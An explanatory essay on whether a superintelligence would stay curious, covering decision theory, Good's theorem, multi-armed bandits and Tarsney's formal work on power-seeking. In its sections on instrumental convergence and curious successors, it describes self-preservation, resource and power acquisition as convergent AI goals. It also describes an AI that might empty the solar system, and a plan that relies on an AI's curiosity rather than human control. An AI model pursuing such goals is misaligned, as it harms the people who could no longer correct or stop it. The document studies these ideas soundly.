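# Whether the instrumental value of information keeps a mature superintelligence curious

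## Curiosity, exploration and the value of information

In decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, the value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts than by acting without it. An agent is anything that picks actions to reach goals, such as a person, an animal or a machine. A driver who checks the traffic before setting out gains something only if the news could change her route. Nearly every agent has goals that it will reach more surely by finding some things out first. Some people who write about the future of artificial intelligence reason that, because any capable agent must investigate the world to succeed, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly all thinking, will always be curious. Whether that follows depends on what "curious" means and on whether an agent ever runs out of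 reasons to investigate.

### Three senses of curiosity

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes three meanings of "curiosity". It can be a pleasure that people value for its own sake. It can be a drive that evolved in animals because it led them to act in useful ways. Or it can be a set of behaviours that help in working out how the world works, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until an explanation turns up.

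*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book on superintelligence, mentions the case of a strange squawk from the bathroom. Suppose a woman hears the squawk and gets up before asking herself whether it matters. The pull she feels is the drive. The behaviours are what she does next: she listens at the door, looks behind the curtain, sees the open window and concludes that a bird got in. Afterwards she is pleased to have solved the mystery and tells her friends about it. She values this pleasure for its own sake, and would think her life poorer if such things stopped interesting her.

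Suppose the building's caretaker investigates the same noise because the tenant reported it. He listens, looks and finds the window just as well as she did, but he feels no urge to know and no pleasure in finding out. On another night the woman, tired and with an early start, may feel the same urge and wish it would go away. She then has the drive without valuing it. Investigating, feeling the drive and valuing it usually occur together in people, which is why the word "curiosity" covers all three.

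Human curiosity has more parts still. Psychologists describe an urge to learn that combines a liking for novelty with a wish to reduce uncertainty, and Scientific American's *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning* reports that this urge may matter most when there is no immediate payoff. People also approve of the urge. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that someone who watches a raccoon fiddle with a sealed container may feel some kinship with it, and that this fondness requires brain machinery beyond whatever makes the raccoon fiddle.

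Soares supports the distinction with a parallel about survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so a machine with almost any task has reason to keep itself intact. That doesn't mean the machine fears death. It could work out that being hit by a truck would leave the coffee unfetched, and reject every plan that involves walking into traffic. Learning may work the same way. An effective AI probably has to notice what confuses it and attend to that until it has a theory it can use, but it might do all this without any feeling about it. Soares argues that "it must do what curious people do" does not entail "it will care about curiosity as they do", and he suspects the second statement is false, though he does not claim that an AI will lack drives. He is right about the entailment, but his suspicion needs separate evidence, because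 a conclusion can be true even when one argument for it fails.

One commenter on Soares's post compares curiosity with play. A kitten has to practise pouncing for months because nobody can copy an adult cat's skill into its brain, whereas engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot cat, which then only needs to adjust to its particular body. On this view, curiosity is useful only when the surroundings are somewhat novel, and when the creature can use what it learns, remember it, and live long enough to make up for the effort of learning. Another commenter grants that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour through planning, but asks how it would become a superintelligence. Curiosity drives are an effective way to train a learner through free play, so the machines people build may well have them. Both comments can be right, because the first is about what a mature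 superintelligence needs and the second is about how it is trained.

### Terminal and instrumental value

Philosophers describe the difference between the woman and the caretaker as one between terminal and instrumental value. Something has terminal value for an agent that wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is a means to something the agent wants for its own sake. Knowing where the noise came from has only instrumental value for the caretaker. Someone who loves dinosaurs and reads everything about them, with no plan to use any of it, gives that knowledge terminal value. Either kind of value can lead a person to study the same fact in the same way.

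The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) contains the best-known statement of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different terminal values (he writes "final" values) will pursue some of the same means, because those means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, getting better technology, acquiring resources, and thinking better, along with gaining many kinds of information. An AI that wants to cure a disease and an AI that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach both need a world model, that is, beliefs about how their surroundings work and what their actions will cause. Both will do better if those beliefs are accurate about the things that matter to their goals.

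Bostrom objects to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's term "basic drives" for advanced AI systems because "drive" suggests a felt urge. He observes that filing a tax return is a widely shared instrumental goal among adults in modern societies, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. An AI could likewise seek information because it is useful, without feeling an urge to.

He also limits the claim about knowledge. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. Learning takes time, effort and storage, and an agent may prefer to know less if these outweigh the benefit. Some agents may want to stay ignorant of certain things. In the standard models, information that will never affect a decision has no value. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests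 part of its own brain.

The larva's life follows a pattern that researchers on learning describe as exploration followed by exploitation. Exploration is trying options in order to learn about them, and exploitation is using the best option known so far. In the textbook case, an agent faces a row of levers that pay out different amounts and has too little time to pull them all. A good strategy is to try several, estimate how much the payoffs vary, and then stay with a good one until time runs out. Exploring means giving up a pull of the best lever found so far, so it is worthwhile only while enough pulls remain to use what the agent learns.

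One objection is that real discoveries do not come from choosing among options with measurable payoffs. Someone might dig in an odd patch of dirt out of curiosity, with no reason to think it important, and find treasure that no calculation would have led them to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the hunch about the dirt itself comes from past payoffs. Evolution tuned people to find squawks very interesting, discoloured ground slightly interesting, and the fact that their hands are still attached in the morning not interesting at all. A mind without those instincts could learn from past lucky finds that information is sometimes useful for unobvious reasons, and adopt a policy of always checking squawks and checking odd ground when that takes little effort. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it widens what "value of information" covers, since an agent can value looking into a kind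 of thing without being able to say what it will find. It also allows for a good deal of exploration that an onlooker would call idle.

### From intelligence to a love of discovery

The argument that a superintelligence will love discovery usually goes as follows. Difficult goals require knowledge, and getting knowledge requires investigation, some of it with no obvious use, because important facts turn up in unlikely places. A mind with no interest in the unknown would miss such facts, and missing one could be fatal. So a superintelligence will delight in finding things out, and will add that delight to itself if its makers left it out.

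Yudkowsky and Soares accept everything up to the last step. They argue that this step depends on a false dilemma between a mind that delights in discovery and one that never bothers to discover anything. The caretaker is neither kind of mind. Bostrom reaches a similar position from a different starting point. He holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any terminal goal, and concludes that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would have scientific curiosity. He lists curiosity with benevolence and a taste for refined culture among the traits that people associate with wisdom because wise humans tend to have them.

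A second gap concerns time. The steps show, at most, that investigation is useful to an agent that still lacks knowledge it could use. They don't justify the word "always". That would follow if the world never ran short of things worth knowing, but whether it does depends on the world and the agent's goals, not on intelligence alone. The hard case is a mature superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all thinking, secure in its resources, that has already done most of the learning useful to its goals. Bostrom argues that an agent with open-ended goals that is about to become the first superintelligence would put a very high instrumental value on improving its mind, because it could gain the power to shape the whole future. But he allows that once it has that power and faces no rival, it may decline to develop a capability for which it foresees no use.

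### Curious successors

The question has drawn attention outside philosophy because some people place their hopes on a curious AI. The most prominent is Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he planned to train its models to be "maximally curious" and expected such an AI to be "pro-humanity" because humanity is more interesting than its absence. In February 2026 he expanded on this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, which requires a mind that exists and is curious, and that a curious mind will help humanity continue because it will want to see where humanity goes. In the same conversation, Musk said he did not expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves, so his plan relies on the machine's curiosity rather than on human control.

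Patel objected that humans also try to understand the universe, yet they do not try to expand the range of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people have at least set up protected zones for them. Patel then asked why an AI would find humans more interesting than whatever it could make out of them. Musk replied that by wiping out humanity, an AI would gain only a few more identical robots and lose all the information in the human story. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) responded that the AI could make its robots different from one another. He also noted that if the aim is for some mind to understand the universe, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

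In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that a maximally curious AI might find human flourishing interesting for a while and then want to learn something else, even if humans are the most interesting thing for many light years. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, and then went back to other experiments once they found out.

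Alexander also doubts that anyone could install the right kind of curiosity, for a reason that bears on Soares's distinction. Training rewards behaviour, and several motives can produce the same behaviour. An AI that uncovers lost cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune would pass any test of curiosity its makers set. But its aim might be complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve most securely by emptying the solar system.

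Musk wants people to build curiosity into the machine, which is different from expecting it to come with intelligence. If he succeeded, knowledge would be a terminal value for the machine, and it would want facts even if it had no use for them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has built artificially curious programs since 1990, comes closer to expecting curiosity to come with intelligence. In a talk published as *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, 2024), he says that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will not become as smart as AIs that have it. In the *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that the will to invent new problems should be a mere by-product of general problem solving, but that evolution apparently wired it into people in advance because it was such a successful bias.

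Schmidhuber's wider picture shows why this argument matters to people who think about AI succeeding humanity. In an essay for Scientific American's *Falling Walls* conference series (2017), he foresees AIs that invent their own goals, spread through the galaxy and eventually fill the reachable universe. He expects humans to play no significant part in this, "But that's OK", because human civilisation is one step on the universe's path towards higher complexity. That consolation depends on the AIs continuing to explore. If they learned what they needed in an early burst and then repeated themselves forever, as Yudkowsky and Soares think possible, the same expansion would look much less like a continuation of anything people value. Schmidhuber does expect interest in each subject to fade, and says some AIs will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don’t fully understand it".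 But he assumes that there will always be another subject to explore.

### Three claims that can come apart

The case against a permanently curious superintelligence combines three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

Bostrom, Musk, Schmidhuber and Soares could all agree that exploration is useful to almost any agent at first. The exceptions are agents that already have all the knowledge their goals require, or that can rely on someone else's.

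Another claim is that exploration stops when learning is no longer worth the resources it takes. This is close to a truism for an agent that values knowledge only as a means, because such an agent has no reason to use resources on an inquiry that could not improve any decision. The dispute is over whether a mature superintelligence would ever reach that point. It would have immense resources to use on small improvements and a very long future in which to benefit from them, and its surroundings might keep changing.

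The last claim is that an agent would drop a separate drive to be curious, or never acquire one. A curiosity drive here is a motive to investigate without calculating what the answer is worth. The claim depends on how an agent acquires its motives and what it would do if it could edit them, so proving that learning eventually stops being useful would not establish it. An agent could investigate forever without such a drive, as a caretaker might in a building that never stopped making noises. It could also keep the drive long after it stopped being useful. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely just calculate the value of information, but they concede that today's language models may end up with instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values. They say this happened to humans, who still do crosswords.

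## When learning is worth its cost

An agent that wants knowledge only as a means needs a way to tell whether a particular inquiry is worth the trouble. The formula for the value of information (VOI) provides one:

VOI = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here a is an action available to the agent, e is a possible result of the inquiry, and P(e) is the probability the agent assigns to e before inquiring. EU(a) is the expected utility of the action, which is the sum of its payoffs in each possible state of the world, weighted by the agent's prior probabilities for those states, the ones it holds before the inquiry. EU(a | e) is the same sum with the posterior probabilities, which the agent holds after taking e into account. The operator "max" gives the highest value among the available actions.

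The left-hand part therefore averages the payoff of whatever action would look best after each possible result. The right-hand part is the payoff of the best choice the agent can make with what it already knows.

*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) traces this way of valuing evidence to a 1931 article by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had it in notes he never published, and the statistician David Blackwell and the mathematician I. J. Good gave it later. The formula leaves out the cost of the inquiry, which the agent can subtract. An inquiry worth more than its cost may still not be the best use of the agent's time, so the agent must also compare its net value with that of the alternatives, such as gathering other evidence or, in Pettigrew's example, making a sandwich.

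### Two ways to process ore

A hypothetical refinery has a process known to yield 100 units of metal per tonne. An engineer proposes a new process that would yield 120 units per tonne with probability p and 60 otherwise. A test would show which yield it gives.

Without the test, the manager expects 60 + 60p units a tonne from the new process, which is better than the known process's 100 only when p is above 2/3. With the test, she uses the new process if it is good and the known one if it is not, so she expects 120p + 100(1 − p), or 100 + 20p. The value of the test is this amount minus the most she could expect without it. When p is below 2/3, she would have stayed with the known process, so the test is worth 20p a tonne. When p is above 2/3, she would have switched, so the test is worth 40(1 − p) a tonne.

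| Probability that the new process is good | Best expected yield without the test | Expected yield with the test | Value of the test, per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 2/3 | 100 | 113.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.9 | 114 | 118 | 4 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The test is worth nothing if the manager is already certain, because it would not change what she does. It is worth most at a probability of 2/3, where she has no preference between the two processes. Its information gain, meaning how far it would move her probabilities on average, is largest at 1/2, where she is most uncertain. An agent that sought the largest change in its beliefs would therefore prefer a test at 1/2 to a test at 2/3, although the test at 2/3 is worth a third more to the refinery.

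Now suppose the refinery has a million tonnes to process and the test costs 1,000 units, or 0.001 units a tonne. Testing is worthwhile only if p is between 0.00005 and 0.999975. A manager who gives the new process one chance in 10,000 of being good should test, since she expects to gain 2,000 units before subtracting the cost of the test. If she gives it one chance in 100,000, she expects to gain only 200 and should not test. She stops investigating while she still has some doubt, and how small that doubt must be depends on the stakes as well as the price of the test.

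### Good's theorem

The value in the table is never negative, and Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general. Suppose an agent is about to choose among some actions and can first learn, for free, which of several possible results is the true one. If it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then picks the action with the highest expected utility, it can expect to do at least as well by learning first as by choosing at once.

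The proof takes three steps. Let a\* be the action that the agent would choose now.

1. The expected utility of a\* now equals the average of its expected utilities after each possible result, weighted by the probability of the result: EU(a\*) = Σₑ P(e) · EU(a\* | e).
2. After any particular result, the best available action is at least as good as a\*, because a\* is still available: EU(a\* | e) ≤ maxₐ EU(a | e).
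3. Averaging over the results therefore gives EU(a\*) ≤ Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e), and the right-hand side is what the agent expects if it learns first.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, reduces the argument to the fact that the maximum of the averages is never greater than the average of the maxima. At p = 1/2 the two processes average 100 and 90, so the maximum is 100. If the manager knew the answer, the best yield would be 120 in one case and 100 in the other, for an average of 110.

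The gain is positive only if some result the agent thinks possible would make a\* no longer the best choice. Free information neither helps nor harms a sea squirt that has settled on its rock.

The same result can be shown on a graph. If the manager plots her best expected yield against p, the line stays flat at 100 until p reaches 2/3, then climbs to 120. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) treats information as a spread of possible posteriors whose average is the prior. On a convex curve, the average height at those posteriors can't be lower than the height at the prior. The value of the refinery's test is the gap between the curve and the straight line that joins its ends. The curve is straight on either side of the bend, so evidence that shifts p a little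 without crossing 2/3 is worth nothing.

Good's result is about expected payoff, so a particular piece of true evidence can still leave someone worse off. In an example from Pettigrew, a person thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so she would stay in. If she learns that it isn't raining, the average rises to 10 and she goes out, but if the day is windy she gets 6 instead of 8. Before she knows the answer, finding out whether it is raining is still worthwhile, because it raises her expected payoff from 8 to about 9.3.

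### Conditions and exceptions

The proof assumes that learning doesn't change what the actions are worth. In Schwarz's example, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography could first read a free summary of the novel's plot, but it would spoil the suspense. Other people can also react to an agent's inquiries. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such reactions can leave everyone worse off. These reactions matter less to a mature superintelligence, which by definition has no rival that could threaten it.

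Another condition is that the agent will handle the evidence correctly. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent that isn't certain it will update by Bayes' rule can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information.

The possible results must also divide up the possibilities without overlapping. In Pettigrew's counterexample, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, its owner will say "rose or teal", and if it is ochre he will say "teal or ochre". A bet on teal wins 3 and loses 2, so someone who has heard nothing should decline it, because she would lose a third of a unit on average. After either answer she thinks teal has an even chance, so she always takes the bet, even though it still loses on average. Her mistake is to update only on the words, since someone who knew how the owner picks his answers would realise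 that "teal or ochre" means the handkerchief is ochre.

Other exceptions concern agents that do not maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of choice allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argues that it is sometimes rational to decide without looking for more evidence, because the risk that it will mislead outweighs the likely benefit.

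Pettigrew uses a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais to explain how such attitudes conflict with Good's theorem. A woman holds one of a hundred lottery tickets. In one choice, she can have £1 million for certain, or a gamble that pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90 and £5 million on the rest. Many people take the certain million. In another, she can have £1 million if her ticket is 90 or higher, or £5 million if it is 91 or higher. Here many people choose the chance of £5 million.

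Suppose someone offers to tell her, before she chooses, whether her ticket is above 89. If it isn't, the two options within each choice pay the same. If it is, each choice is between a certain £1 million and ten chances in eleven of £5 million. If she would then gamble, the news makes her give up the certain million she prefers in one choice. If she would then take the million, the news makes her give up the gamble she prefers in the other. So in one of the two choices she would rather not know.

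Agents that can't settle on a single probability face a similar problem. Some theorists advise them to consider every probability their evidence allows and pick the action whose worst expected payoff is highest. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can have negative value for such an agent if it has to act on what it learns, but not if it can follow a plan that ignores the result. An agent that can bind itself to a plan in advance therefore avoids this problem.

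All of these exceptions are reasons to turn down free knowledge. None of them gives an agent a reason to seek more knowledge than Good's theorem does, so they don't support the hope that a superintelligence will stay curious.

London and Mohseni extend the theorem to agents that are unsure about their own values and options, not just about the world. Someone who has thought only of "dividing the orange" may notice on reflection that she could take the seeds and leave the rind, or the reverse, and that she cares which. Because she can then pick the better version, reflection has strictly positive expected value under broad conditions. One condition is that she thinks the versions might differ in value to her. A mature superintelligence that had already drawn every distinction it cares about would no longer meet that condition.

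### Information as a convergent instrumental goal

Good's theorem applies to agents with any goals, so it lends natural support to the claim that nearly every agent will seek information. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) uses the theorem to state that claim formally in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a limited number of outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. One situation gives the agent more power than another, in his simplest sense, if it offers all the same lotteries and some more. Tarsney imagines an agent with random goals. No outcome is more likely than any other to be its favourite, no pattern of preferences is impossible, and the agent almost certainly cares about some difference between outcomes.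 It maximises expected utility and picks at random when its options tie.

He defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a ranking of situations:

- It is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one.
- It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation.
- It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher-ranked situation with probability 1.

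Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can always do what it would have done without it. Tarsney concludes that having the information is at least weakly convergent. It is strictly convergent if it adds lotteries, and absolutely convergent if it widens the agent's options in every direction, so that whatever the agent wants, it can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

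These definitions are weaker than they may sound, as the refinery example shows. Let the outcomes be the three possible yields from one tonne, 60, 100 and 120, and replace the manager with an agent that has random goals. Suppose p is neither 0 nor 1. Whatever the test shows, an agent that likes 100 best will use the known process, and an agent that likes 100 least will use the new one. Only an agent that ranks 100 between the other two would act on the result. If agents never value two outcomes equally, this is one random agent in three.

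The remaining two-thirds are indifferent, and half of them will take the free test by chance. This means two-thirds of random agents choose the test, so it counts as strictly convergent. But if taking the test meant giving up anything, every indifferent agent would refuse, and at most a third of all agents would still choose it. Information never harms any of these agents, but that doesn't show that most of them would give up anything to get it.

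Tarsney argues that an agent, whatever its goals, will accept some small enough risk to reach a situation that widens its options in every direction, but may not accept any risk to reach one that merely adds some options. He says that information is almost never completely free and that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, but he thinks the idealised result is still informative, as Good's theorem is.

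He also proves that no ranking of all situations can be convergent in his sense, which requires weak convergence throughout and strict convergence wherever one situation ranks above another. In an example with ten possible outcomes, one situation lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one of them to a probability of 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first situation, where it succeeds for certain, to the second, where it succeeds with probability 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because 1/4 is better than 1/9. Which situation a random agent is more likely to prefer depends on which kinds of goals are common.

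Similarly, an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals often can't predict whether it will spend resources on an inquiry or use them for something else.

Tarsney thinks convergence is a better guide to agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty or something close to it. His framework predicts that such an agent will seek information while gaining power, but it also implies, though he does not draw this conclusion, that the agent will have little use for more information once it has that power. An agent with absolute power already has every possible lottery, so information can't add any. If its power is nearly absolute, information can add very little to its expected utility, because expected utility changes only slightly when the set of lotteries changes slightly. Tarsney does say that absolute power may be impossible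 if outcomes differ in enough detail, and an agent whose goals depend on very fine details might remain well short of it.

### How fast repeated evidence loses its value

Evidence tends to come in pieces, none of them conclusive. Suppose the refinery's test is right only 80 per cent of the time, that separate runs err independently, and that the manager gives the new process one chance in ten of being good. One favourable result would raise that chance to 31 per cent, and two would raise it to 64 per cent, just short of the two-thirds at which she would switch. Paying for only one or two runs therefore gains her nothing, because no result could change her choice. Three favourable results would raise the chance to 88 per cent, and three runs are worth 0.74 units a tonne. Five are worth 1.23, seven 1.54 and nine 1.72. No number of runs can be worth more than 2, the value of a conclusive test.

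In 1984, Radner and Stiglitz generalised the reason why the first runs are worthless. According to *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, they showed that under certain conditions the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero, so useful information must bring increasing returns over some range. This depends partly on how one measures an amount of information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) describes a natural measure on which returns diminish from the start.

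The decline after the early runs matters more for an agent that has already learned a great deal. In *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, Moscarini and Smith (2002) studied an agent that buys n independent observations and then picks from a fixed list of actions. They found that the gap between the value of n observations and the value of certainty eventually shrinks in proportion to ρⁿ/√n, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when each observation better distinguishes the possible states of the world. The value of one more observation falls at the same rate.

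For a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, ρ is 0.8, so eventually each extra run closes about a fifth of the remaining gap. The exact formulas exclude simple yes-or-no tests, whose value rises in uneven steps, but the underlying rate is the same. With more than two possible states, the two that are hardest to tell apart determine the rate, whatever the agent wants or believes.

Cutting the price of evidence therefore adds little to the amount worth buying. Moscarini and Smith show that when the price is low, the number of observations an agent should buy grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the price falls. With the 80 per cent test, a tenfold cut justifies about ten more runs, and a millionfold cut about sixty. Raising the stakes by the same factor has the same effect.

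Better evidence also reduces how much of it is worth gathering. If the test were right 99 per cent of the time, ρ would be about 0.2, and a tenfold price cut would justify only one or two more runs. Greater intelligence may have a similar effect, because a mind that learns more from each observation needs fewer of them to settle a question. A superintelligence might therefore finish learning about some matters after what people would consider a brief look.

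These results have limits. Moscarini and Smith's agent starts with fixed beliefs and goals and orders all its evidence at once before making a single choice. When choices repeat over time, every action can also teach the agent something. Moscarini and Smith contrast their result with one by the statistician Enno Mammen, who asked in 1986 for the most an extra observation could be worth across all possible beliefs and all payoffs within fixed limits. That maximum falls only in proportion to 1/n.

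The fixed list of actions also matters. Suppose the manager has to set a furnace temperature instead of choosing between two processes, and her loss grows with the square of her error. With n independent measurements, her average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is much slower than exponential decline. The number of measurements worth buying then grows with the square root of the price cut, so if each measurement were a million times cheaper, it would be worth buying a thousand times as many. But at any fixed price above zero, the next measurement still eventually costs more than it is worth.

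## Why an ideal learner explores first and may then stop

The refinery manager could run her tests before she chose a process, but many agents can learn only by acting, which means giving up the payoff of a safer action. Mathematicians study this problem by treating the textbook row of levers as slot machines whose payout rates a gambler does not know. Each pull may win her money, and it gives her information about that machine only. Even with the best possible strategy, she may stop experimenting while she is still wrong about which machine pays best.

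### What another pull is worth

Suppose each pull pays either 1 unit or nothing, and each machine has its own fixed chance of winning. To the gambler, a win on the next pull counts for d times as much as a win now, a win on the pull after that counts for d² times as much, and so on, where d is her discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. She makes the same choices as she would if she didn't discount but the casino had a 1 − d chance of closing for good after every pull. With d = 0.75, the pulls after the eighth make up only about a tenth of the total weight she gives to all pulls. With d = 0.99, it takes about 230 pulls to reach that point. This number of pulls is her effective horizon, beyond which payoffs count for little.

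In 1974 John Gittins and D. M. Jones showed that she can solve her problem by computing one number for each machine, the Gittins index, and always pulling the machine with the highest index. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes the index as the highest price worth paying for the chance to keep playing. If the casino charged a fee for each pull and let her quit whenever she liked, the index would be the highest fee at which she would still play.

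Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, write the index as a ratio:

Index = max over τ of E[r₀ + d·r₁ + … + d^(τ−1)·r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + d + … + d^(τ−1)]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the payoffs of successive pulls, and τ is the number of pulls she makes before quitting, which can depend on her results so far. E is the average over everything she thinks might happen. The top of the ratio is her expected discounted winnings, and the bottom is the discounted number of pulls. The index is the highest ratio that any quitting rule can achieve.

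If the gambler thinks every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for an untried machine, she expects to win half the time. If d is 0.75 and she plays until her first loss, she expects 1.13 discounted wins from 1.85 discounted pulls, a ratio of 0.61. This is more than a half because she leaves bad machines quickly and stays longer on good ones. The best quitting rule lets her continue after one loss if she has already won twice. It raises the ratio to 0.621, which is the index.

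The table below gives the index for an untried machine and for two balanced records. *Gittens Index* (2019), a short explainer, reproduces the values at 0.75 from Gittins's 1979 paper, and Villar and colleagues calculated the values at 0.99.

| Record so far | Win rate she expects | Index at d = 0.75 | Index at d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.870 |
| 1 win, 1 loss | 0.5 | 0.576 | 0.784 |
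| 2 wins, 2 losses | 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.731 |

If she already knew that a machine won exactly half the time, its index would be 0.5 at any discount factor. The amount by which an untried machine's index exceeds 0.5 is therefore what she would pay for the chance to learn something useful. The patient gambler would pay an extra 0.37 a pull, three times as much as the impatient one, because she has more pulls left in which to use a good machine if she finds one. The extra amount shrinks as she learns. At d = 0.99 the index falls to 0.695 after three wins and three losses, 0.670 after four of each and 0.650 after five of each.

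The same pattern holds when payoffs vary continuously. For payoffs that follow a bell curve, *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* proves that greater uncertainty about a machine's average payoff never lowers its index. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) shows that for a very patient gambler, the index is close to the highest average payoff that is still plausible given what she has seen. Further trials narrow the range of plausible averages.

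The index strategy is optimal only under certain conditions. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, point out that each machine must stay unchanged while the gambler plays another, so the result does not cover worlds that change on their own, which are discussed later. Play must also continue forever, with the kind of discounting described here. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives an example with a fixed end date where the index strategy is not optimal, although it behaves almost identically to the optimal strategy for two machines and short games.

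### Settling on the worse machine

Suppose the casino also has a machine that pays 0.6 on every pull. Under the rule in *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017), the gambler experiments with an uncertain machine while its index is above this sure payoff, and takes the sure payoff once the index falls below it.

Suppose the untried machine's true win rate is 0.8, which makes it the better machine, though the gambler doesn't know this. At d = 0.99 its index is 0.870, so she tries it. If she loses, the index drops to 0.701 and she tries again. If she loses again, it drops to 0.567 and she moves to the sure machine. From then on she learns nothing about the machine she left, so its index stays at 0.567 and she never goes back. This machine loses its first two plays 4 per cent of the time, so the best possible strategy has at least a 4 per cent chance of leaving her on the worse machine for ever.

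She is right to leave. After two losses she still gives the abandoned machine a 6.4 per cent chance of having a win rate above 0.6, but she would expect to lose more by checking than she would gain. A gambler with d = 0.75 leaves sooner, after a single loss or after a win followed by a loss, so she abandons the better machine within two pulls 36 per cent of the time.

The economist Michael Rothschild published the general result in 1974, using a shop instead of a casino. A shopkeeper doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each of two prices, and he learns something about the price he is charging from every sale or refusal. Rothschild proved that a shopkeeper who experiments optimally will eventually settle on one price, with a positive probability that it is the less profitable one. Two identical shops can therefore end up charging different prices permanently, each with no reason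 to experiment further.

A learner that wants to be sure of finding the best option needs a different aim from the gambler's. Villar and colleagues describe one that the statistician Herbert Robbins proposed in 1952, which is to make the average loss per pull, compared with always using the best machine, shrink to zero whatever the true win rates are. This requires the learner to keep trying every machine for ever, including those that look worse. Villar and colleagues also simulated clinical trials, with treatments as the machines and recoveries as the wins. Strategies that maximise recoveries gave more patients the better treatment than a conventional trial does, but severely reduced the trial's statistical power to show which treatment was better. A doctor who cares only about these patients would accept that, because she values knowing which treatment is better only as a means to their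 recovery.

### A failed trial at step 100

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a simple example of an agent that stops exploring. At each step the agent presses one of two buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of 1/2. The doubtful button either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on.

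The agent begins with a probability of 1/2 that the doubtful button will never pay. Its probability that the button starts paying at step i is 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)), which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1 and 1/24 for step 2. The discount factor is 0.9, and Cohen and colleagues scale all values so that a reward of 1 at every step from now on is worth 1.

If the agent only ever presses the safe button, it can expect 0.5. Suppose it tries the doubtful button once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 the button gives a reward and the agent keeps pressing it, which is worth 1. Otherwise the agent gets nothing at step 0 and 1/2 at every later step, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The plan is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875. A Bayes-optimal agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the plan with the highest expected reward, taking into account what it will learn on the way, so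 it must explore early on.

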